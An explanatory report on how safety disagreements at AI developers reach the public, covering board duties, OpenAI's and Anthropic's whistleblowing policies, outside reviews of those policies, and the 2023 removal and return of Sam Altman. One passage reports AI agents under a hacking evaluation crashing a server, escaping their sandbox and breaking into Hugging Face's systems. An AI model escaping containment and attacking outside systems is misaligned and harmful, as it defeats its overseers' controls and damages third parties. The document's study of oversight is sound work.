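# Whistleblowing and internal dissent at AI labs: how disagreement about safety reaches the public

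## How disagreement about safety arises at an AI developer and who can see it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems employ many people who believe those systems could do serious harm. These people often disagree with one another and with their employers over how much testing a model needs and how long its release can wait. Most of this disagreement stays inside the company, but some becomes public when a board dismisses a chief executive, a researcher resigns and explains why, somebody gives documents to a reporter, or a lawsuit forces executives to testify. The best-known case began in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

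In a smaller episode from 2022, Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 model on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them. OpenAI had set up a joint safety board with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review new models before release, but the board had not approved the test. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026. People could reasonably disagree about such a decision. A limited trial teaches engineers things that laboratory tests miss and exposes fewer people than a full launch, but a review held afterwards cannot protect the people in the trial.

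At least some OpenAI employees knew about the test. One independent director heard about it from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to Windows Central's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Altman had not told the board, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the journalist Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI. If that employee had kept quiet, the directors might have gone on assuming that the panel reviewed everything. The public found out about the test later, from journalists.

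The official route upward is more orderly. A researcher tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and reads the raw results. A manager typically gets a summary and a launch date. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI then assesses the risk and recommends safeguards, and that Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of directors can step in. Details and doubts tend to get lost along the way. For example, a researcher's wish for two more weeks of tests can reach the top as a line about planned follow-up work.

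Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how little outsiders can learn about internal disagreement over safety. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents, programs that work through tasks on their own, to this evaluation, and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents then escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, assembled these dates, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. It could not establish whether the directors' safety committee had known of the earlier trouble, and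 its chronology leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI argued against resuming the tests.

### What directors do, and what they must keep to themselves

A board of directors oversees a company or nonprofit, approves its largest decisions, and appoints its chief executive, whom it can also dismiss. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, Elon Musk's expert witness on governance at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, described choosing and evaluating the chief executive as a particularly important duty. He also said a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, according to the report.

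Directors owe the organisation a fiduciary duty, mainly to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). The duty of loyalty also requires them to keep board discussions confidential. A director who thinks a release is reckless can question the executives, vote against it, have the objection recorded in the minutes, or resign. Telling a reporter what colleagues said in the meeting would usually breach the duty, even if the director's concern is sincere. Confidentiality makes executives more willing to bring the board bad news, but it also means that a deeply divided board can look united to outsiders until it acts.

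In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, but they may not simply wait for those reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that managers had received repeated warnings of listeria, but that the board had no system for hearing about food safety.

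A board with a reporting system still depends on the accuracy of the reports. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in a podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, and that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch (Fortune, 2024). In one instance described in Hagey's book, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint panel with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Toner helped remove Altman, so she is hardly a neutral witness. An independent review commissioned by OpenAI attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

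Senior executives can be in the same position as directors. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the Musk case that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. If Murati's account is right, she needed a second source to learn whether the model required a review, even though she was two steps from the researchers.

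In other industries, internal audit gives the board such a source. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a common arrangement called the Three Lines Model. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who help and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of senior management that checks whether the first two lines are working and reports directly to the board. Schuett argues that such a team would give AI developers' directors a more accurate picture of risk and give worried employees somewhere to take their concerns. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that management can capture it, and that its value depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. That last condition may be the hardest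 to meet with AI models.

### Who controls OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Since its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation it controls, OpenAI Group. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation owns about 26 percent of the Group, but it controls the Group's board through a special class of share and would keep that control if it sold its stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

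The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not investors' returns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk case that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback.

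Critics doubt that the committee can see enough of the company's work to oversee it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment from October 2026, counts eleven Foundation directors, all but two of whom also sit on the Group's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a researcher on keeping AI systems aligned with human interests. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined in September and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence, as of September, that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. If that is still so, the committee has the power to stop a release but relies for information mainly on the people who want to go ahead with it.

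Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation that announced the closing of its initial public offering on November 20, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the board's seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Trust had four trustees and one empty seat in late October. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the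 former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

On most other shareholder votes, including the election of the remaining three directors, Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1 percent, so public shareholders can never outvote them. These voting rules don't determine who decides on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that such a decision go to the board. The trustees are even further removed from the decision, since their main power is to replace directors.

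Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. No foundation or trust sits above DeepMind. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and other businesses, and a dispute over one model has to pass through many levels of executives before it reaches them.

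### Dissent, whistleblowing and leaks

Internal dissent is disagreement with a company's direction or decisions by someone who works there or sits on its board. Whistleblowing is narrower. Under the most widely used definition, which the organisational scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave in 1985, it occurs when a current or former member of an organisation discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act.

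Whistleblowing requires some wrongdoing and a recipient with some power to act, but the recipient can be inside the company. The employee who told an OpenAI director about the India test fits the definition fairly well, since Microsoft had bypassed an agreed review and a director could do something about it. OpenAI might answer that Microsoft, not OpenAI, controlled the practice. A researcher who tells a manager that two weeks of testing is too short is plainly dissenting, but not necessarily whistleblowing, because a practice is not illegitimate just because a colleague would have been more careful. Much disagreement about AI safety is of this second type, since few laws specify how safe a model must be and people argue about whether to accept a risk that nobody can measure well. Legal definitions are often narrower than Near and Miceli's, so someone can be a whistleblower in their sense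 and have no statutory protection.

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to an outsider, usually with the source unnamed. Some leaks are whistleblowing, because they reveal wrongdoing to a reporter whose story may force a response. Others reveal a launch date or are meant to get back at a colleague. A confidentiality agreement may forbid both kinds without distinguishing between them.

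### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that an unhappy member of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things by complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people put off leaving and try voice first, though it can also lead them to keep quiet and hope. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave. But where leaving is easy, those who care most tend to go early, and the organisation loses the people who would have argued hardest. AI researchers can usually leave easily because rival companies compete to hire them.

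Hirschman also considered organisations whose output affects everyone, including former members. Parents who take their child out of a failing public school still live in a town that the school has served badly. A researcher who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe is in much the same position, because they would still be in danger after resigning. This is a reason to stay and argue, even at a company they no longer trust, and equally a reason to keep objecting after they leave, which is why exit and voice so often occur together in this field.

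When employees leave an AI developer without publicly explaining why, their departure is hard to interpret. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced a departure days before the Hugging Face attack. This could have been a protest or a move to a better job.

The table lists the ways in which dissent reaches the public.

| Route | Who uses it | Is the source named? | Can the company prevent it? |
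|---|---|---|---|
| Act of the board, such as dismissing a chief executive | Directors | Yes, though their reasons may stay private | Executives have no veto; staff and investors can press for a reversal |
| Leak to a journalist | Employees, executives, directors | Usually not | Partly, by restricting access and dismissing leakers |
| Resignation with a public explanation | Departing staff and directors | Yes | It cannot stop the departure; contracts may limit what the person says |
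| Joint letter or public statement | Current staff, sometimes with former staff | Often, though some sign anonymously | Rarely, though fear of retaliation keeps some from signing |
| Report to a regulator | Current and former staff | Often to the regulator, seldom to the public | Often not lawfully; the public learns of it only if someone discloses it |
| Lawsuit or official investigation | Parties, and witnesses under oath | Usually | Partly, by settling or asking a court to seal documents |
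| Securities filing | A listed company, about a director who resigns over a disagreement | Yes | Not where the law requires the filing, though the company drafts it |

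## Reporting a concern inside the company

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI thinks a new model needs two more weeks of testing, and their manager disagrees. The researcher can then take the concern to the company's internal reporting channel. OpenAI's channel is the easiest to follow from outside because the company has published two versions of its policy, which differ in how they would apply to this researcher.

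### From the researcher's desk to the board

OpenAI (2024) published the first version of its policy for raising concerns, three pages long, in October 2024, a few months after a public dispute over the restrictive agreements it had asked staff to sign. A researcher who objected to a launch could go to a manager, human resources, the legal team, or the Integrity Line, a round-the-clock service that also takes anonymous reports. OpenAI would investigate allegations of misconduct, meaning a breach of the law or of company rules, and it sent some categories of misconduct straight to the board's Audit Committee. But it treated an objection to a launch as a concern about a business decision and referred it to the team responsible for the subject, so the objection could return to the people who had set the launch date. OpenAI set itself no deadlines, and it decided case by case whether to tell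 the person who raised the concern the result.

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced this with a 13-page policy that has a separate category for AI safety. The category covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, so a researcher no longer has to allege that somebody broke a rule. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

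OpenAI still prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because settling them takes a lot of context. But the researcher can take the concern to the Compliance team at any point, either directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. Compliance and experts on the subject then review whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If the right executives knew about the request for two more weeks and turned it down, Compliance can conclude that they made a proper business decision and take the report no further.

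Compliance can also send the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks before a release, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt the launch, but the policy gives the researcher no right to bring a concern to it. The employee who told an OpenAI director about Microsoft's test in India did so directly, without going through Compliance.

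The new policy sets deadlines only for misconduct reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. In some cases, including harassment and retaliation, it may also contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has retaliated. For a safety concern, Compliance promises only to tell the person who raised it when the review has ended. This is a serious omission because a model may be days from release, and a review that finishes after the release is of little use to the researcher.

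OpenAI says the safety review is not a formal investigation but a way to improve decisions, which people can disagree about in good faith. This seems fair, since an investigator can establish whether somebody falsified a test result but can't establish in the same way that two more weeks would have been wise. But it gives staff a reason to frame their concerns as misconduct where they can. Intentionally violating OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so a researcher can get an investigation and a deadline by showing that a manager knowingly skipped a required test, but not by objecting that the test is too weak.

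### What the outside reviewers found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in 2024 to support insiders at AI companies, had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside specialists and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical: the stronger role for Compliance, the separate safety category, and the deadlines. The credit for the deadlines seems generous, because they don't apply to the safety category.

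AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal team, human resources and the executives. Independence matters because a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company, not the person reporting. AIWI also found no way to appeal an outcome, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who thinks Compliance got it wrong. Someone reporting a senior executive would face both problems.

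OpenAI forbids retaliation, and somebody who retaliates can lose their job, but a promise in a company policy doesn't usually create a right that a court will enforce. American technology companies also typically employ staff at will, so they can dismiss someone without giving a reason. OpenAI's policy leaves it free to claim legal privilege over its discussions of a report, which an employee might need as evidence in a retaliation case. AIWI also found no commitment to some steps that California's SB 53 requires of internal channels, such as monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

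OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy before the recommendations arrived, so it is hard to say how much the review changed. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may already do in practice some of what the document omits. In a statement with the new policy, OpenAI (2026) said it protects employees' right to raise issues, including about AI safety, and to disclose information to government agencies. It also said employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cited the technology's importance to national security.

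The same policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, which Compliance and other teams may investigate. Compliance could therefore hear a researcher's safety concern and later investigate the researcher for discussing it with an outsider. It can be unclear which disclosures are authorised when someone's work involves outside evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by AIWI's founder and two co-authors, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and that the researchers replied in a letter that they had stayed within their jobs.

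### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. Unlike OpenAI's, it did not follow a scandal. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards Anthropic commits to as its models grow more capable. Staff can report anonymously through a platform run by NAVEX, an outside provider. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan, but reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published.

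Anthropic's route is shorter than OpenAI's and leads to an executive who knows the company's commitments well. But that executive is responsible for carrying them out and might be slow to find a breach. An employee who wanted two more weeks of testing would also need to show that the company had committed to that testing.

When Anthropic relaxes its commitments, employees can report fewer kinds of breach. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, criticised Anthropic for retreating in version 3.0 from earlier pledges to pause development. An employee who thinks the company should pause may then have no breach to report, even if the argument for pausing is strong.

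Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promised to check how its policy works through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. AIWI called this a first among the leading AI companies, though it did not know what Anthropic would measure. Anthropic had previously shared some informal information about use of the channel in a review with the AI evaluator METR.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published

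AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, and more than 35 signatories joined it. At the start, five of the six companies it addressed had not published a whistleblowing policy, according to the campaign's launch text, *Call on AI Companies*. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Meta and Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

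The campaign rates how much a company discloses about its policy, not how good the policy is. A company reaches level 0 by disclosing that a policy exists, and level 1 by publishing it in enough detail for outsiders to assess. Level 2 requires disclosing results, such as how many reports the company received, how it resolved them, and how many of the people who made them later left. In June 2026, AIWI's *AI Companies* listed OpenAI at level 1 and the other five companies, including Anthropic, at level 0. Anthropic's rating may have been out of date, since AIWI had earlier treated the company's partial policy as a move up.

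The table shows what each company had made public by mid-2026 and an earlier score for the quality of its policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave the scores, apparently out of 10, before OpenAI revised its policy and Anthropic published its own.

| Company | What outsiders could read by mid-2026 | Policy quality, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The full policy | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | The policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 4.7 |
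| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct, but not the internal policies | 4.9 |
| Meta | At most, fragments | 2.2 |
| xAI | Confirmation that a policy exists | 1.0 |

Google DeepMind had the highest score, although outsiders could not read its internal policies. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that it acknowledged concerns within 7 days, gave updates within 30 and reached an outcome within 90. It also said that people who raised concerns could go to regulators if it missed those deadlines. The public has only the company's own account of this process, but as described it is better than anything OpenAI offers for safety concerns.

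xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported in the same survey that its policy covers violations of law and sets no deadlines. Our researcher, who alleges no illegality, would have nothing to report there. Earlier in 2025 xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept the policy private because it applied only to xAI employees, a reason that would cover nearly any staff policy.

Meta's policy seems to have improved since the late-2025 score. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute called the policy's quality reasonable, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

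AIWI argues that publishing a reporting procedure would do a company little harm, since the procedure contains no trade secrets, and says that ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro publish theirs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists publication as one way for a company to make its policy readily available to staff. A lawyer or someone considering a job offer can check a published policy for gaps like the one in OpenAI's deadlines, but can't tell from it whether managers follow the policy.

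### Do internal reports prevent harm?

The main evidence comes from ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. According to AIWI, which cites the study in support of its campaign, firms with more internal reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts were lower.

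In the study, firms with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, even though more wrongdoing should produce more complaints. A plausible explanation is that employees report problems where they trust the channel, and managers then fix those problems before they reach court. But the study found only an association, and well-run firms may have both more active hotlines and fewer lawsuits. The finding is also more relevant to misconduct than to disputes over AI risk. An early report of accounting fraud can help a firm stop it and avoid a fine, but a firm that releases an under-tested model may face no lawsuit if nothing goes wrong.

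None of the six AI developers that AIWI rates publishes figures on the whistleblowing reports it receives, so outsiders can't make even this rough comparison between them. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

The internal audit team that Jonas Schuett proposes for AI developers could give directors the missing information without making it public. In companies with a strong audit function, the board's audit committee typically approves the team's budget and the choice of its head, so an executive can't easily cut its funding or replace its head. At OpenAI, such a team could sample the safety concerns that Compliance closed, check whether the experts had the full test results, and tell the directors how long each review took. It could also tell the Safety and Security Committee about concerns that Compliance never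 escalated.

This would partly address AIWI's worries about independence, but it probably wouldn't settle the argument over two more weeks. Auditors are good at checking whether a company followed its process, but people with enough technical knowledge to judge the test itself would often come from the same small group of researchers who designed it.

### When the internal channel fails

Most people who take a concern outside their company seem to have raised it inside first. About three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first reported internally, according to the agency's 2021 report, which AIWI cites. The Transformer article, by a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, describes a similar pattern. Sources usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and almost all then try an official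 channel before they approach a reporter or a legislator. However, a journalist hears only from people whose employers did not fix the problem.

Employees who report a concern internally risk retaliation. In 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented, the person had first reported internally, according to AIWI. This figure doesn't measure how likely internal reporters are to suffer retaliation. It would be high anyway if most people report internally first, and a company can hardly punish somebody it doesn't know has complained. But it helps explain why the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to be very careful with company channels, especially those that lawyers run.

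Some AI employees fear the consequences of using internal reporting channels, even without having tried them. Many of the current and former insiders that AIWI, a whistleblower charity, interviewed did not know about their employer's system or did not understand it. One person in its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. These accounts come from a few people who were willing to talk to the charity, so they can't show how common the fear is. But when employees are afraid even to ask about a channel, some won't use it to report concerns.

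A researcher whose report is rejected can no longer suppose that senior people haven't heard about the problem. They know that the company heard and went ahead, and if they gave their name, they have already taken on part of the risk. Silence can have the same effect. With a deadline, the researcher knows when the company has failed to act. Without one, they have to guess, as a launch date approaches, whether Compliance is still working on the report or has set it aside.

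The law in some places recognises this sequence. OpenAI explains in its appendix for the European Union that the law may protect a disclosure to the media if the person has already reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The main part of the policy, which applies to staff in San Francisco, has no such provision for the media, but it lets staff go to a regulator, the police or Congress at any time without telling OpenAI first. That is useful to somebody who has seen a crime or a breach of SB 53. The researcher who wanted two more weeks may find that no agency has the power to order the extra time, and a journalist may be the only outsider willing to listen.

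## What the public saw when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman

A board that distrusts its chief executive can remove him itself, whereas a researcher with a concern has to persuade someone else to act. Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. Over the next five days, the public saw OpenAI go through two interim chief executives and a staff revolt before Altman returned, but did not learn what he had said or hidden to lose the board's trust.

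### From the dismissal to the return

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, so Sutskever and the three independents could dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft or any other investor.

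OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had hindered their work and that they no longer had confidence in him, but they gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and said Greg Brockman would step down as chair but stay at the company. Brockman quit soon afterwards, and several senior researchers left the same day.

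The news surprised OpenAI's executives too. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sent staff a memo, which Axios published in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that after several conversations with the board, executives could say "definitively" that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", which was gentler than the board's own wording because both sides can be at fault for such a breakdown.

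Altman spent the weekend in talks about returning, and on Sunday he posted a photograph of himself at OpenAI's office with a guest badge. That night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the company's third chief executive in three days. Shear replaced Murati. The directors had called her exceptionally qualified on Friday, but she had since begun working to bring Altman back. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

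Shear had argued publicly for slowing down work on advanced AI, which made his appointment as interim CEO look like a clue to the board's motives. But in a 1 a.m. post, reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have accepted without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. He also wrote that the removal had "been handled very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator.

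By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which carried a Financial Times report. The letter demanded that every current director resign. Sutskever signed it although he was a director himself, had voted for the dismissal, and had told the company about Shear's appointment only the night before. He had come under growing pressure from staff over the weekend. He wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI.

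Late on Tuesday, November 21, Pacific time, the two sides reached a deal to bring Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that Shear, who had held the job for about 72 hours, was "deeply pleased by this result". Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board that included the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not regain their board seats.

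In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor also announced a non-voting observer for Microsoft and an independent review of the events. Altman thanked the directors who had dismissed him, wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, and praised employees for standing firm. He did not mention the accusation that he had been less than candid.

### Why the directors said so little

When companies remove a chief executive, they usually offer faint praise or a line about spending time with family, as Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) pointed out. OpenAI's directors instead publicly made a serious accusation without supporting it. They might have aroused less curiosity by being vaguer, or won over some of the staff by giving more detail.

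In May 2024, Toner said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that the four directors had told almost nobody in advance apart from their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board if he found out. This explains why nobody had prepared the staff or Microsoft for the news, but not why the directors stayed quiet after Friday, when Altman already knew.

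In a 2025 interview on *The Cognitive Revolution*, Helen Toner gave other reasons for still holding back some details. Former directors have confidentiality obligations that former employees don't. Lawyers in ongoing court cases could compare her statements and make trouble over small discrepancies. People had also told her things in confidence, and she did not want to involve them. She added that the details she was leaving out were mostly boring and would not change the overall picture.

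Confidentiality explains Toner's silence after she left the board better than it explains the board's silence in November. Individual directors have to keep board discussions private, but the board as a whole can decide what its organisation discloses. The four people who had dismissed Altman were the entire board from Friday until the deal, so they could probably have authorised a fuller statement if they had agreed on one.

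Protecting the people who had talked to the directors may have mattered more. According to Toner, two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they couldn't trust Altman, and backed this up with screenshots and other documents. She also said employees were afraid of retaliation. If the board had published specific incidents, Altman might have worked out who had described them, and those people would have had to work under him if he came back. Toner has mentioned confidences only in general terms, so we can only infer that they limited what the board said that weekend. Later disclosures make this more plausible. Sutskever had compiled memos about Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), and Murati has since testified to concerns of her own.

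The directors also had legal reasons to be careful, though this too is an inference. Accusing a named executive of specific lies can lead to a defamation suit, and by Monday some of OpenAI's investors were looking for legal ways to force the board to reverse its decision. According to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), Toner told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had also pressured her, warning that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately.

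Toner considered this an intimidation tactic. She answered that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission. She had a serious argument for this, because the directors served a nonprofit whose mission came before investors' returns. But it was a terrible thing for employees to hear about their own workplace, and they quoted a version of it against the board in their letter.

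The directors acted quickly. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for the new board, found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns. Toner, however, described several weeks of intensive discussion. Both accounts could be accurate if the directors thought hard about whether to dismiss Altman but much less about the week that would follow. WilmerHale found that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Axios that the directors had expected a campaign from outside but not near-unanimous opposition from staff.

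This misjudgement is probably the simplest explanation for Friday's brief announcement. Directors who expect a fairly orderly handover have little reason to prepare a public case against the person they are replacing. By the time they needed one, they were negotiating with Altman's supporters and had lost Sutskever's support.

### The explanations that other people supplied

Because the directors gave no account of their motive, people tried to infer it from what they knew about them. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that some employees, after hearing a remark about making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, suspected the board thought OpenAI was developing AI too fast. Over the weekend, Lightcap and Shear both denied that safety was the motive, but neither had been on the board when it made the decision, and speculation continued.

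Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' beliefs. In the opinion article *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he attacked their "religion of 'effective altruism'" and what he saw as misplaced worry about existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophes caused by AI. Toner had ties to it, so his explanation was easy to believe. Khosla made a real argument about who should sit on a company's board, but he also had money at stake.

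Another theory concerned a supposed scientific breakthrough. Reuters reported that employees had written to the directors about a project called Q*, and that this letter had contributed to the dismissal. Toner said in 2025 that the story was "totally false". She said the directors had known about the research, which later led to OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models, but had received no such letter. She had not corrected the story earlier because she did not want to reveal confidential work, so it circulated for more than a year without a denial from one of the few people who could have given one.

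The person who spoke to Axios that Tuesday said that no single incident had led to the dismissal. By this account, most of the directors had gradually come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid, and they felt they couldn't oversee the safe development of AI if they couldn't trust what he told them. This less dramatic account has held up better than the others. It was close to the board's Friday announcement, but many observers assumed that such a drastic step needed a bigger cause.

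### Money and loyalty in the staff letter

The employees' letter, printed in full in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, was mostly about the directors' competence. The signatories complained that executives had asked many times for specific facts but never received written evidence. They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and undermining OpenAI's mission. They said they might leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors, and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

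Albert Hirschman argued that a complaint carries more weight when people can credibly leave, and almost all of OpenAI's employees could. Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for every one of them, and rivals were also trying to recruit them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. If they had left, the directors could hardly have run an AI developer with the remaining 23 employees.

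Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that OpenAI was in the final stages of arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and that the dismissal had put the deal in doubt. The sale was back on track after Altman's return. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If the 770 employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The real average would have been lower because other holders could sell too, and some employees surely owned far more than others. Thrive was also among the investors trying to arrange Altman's return.

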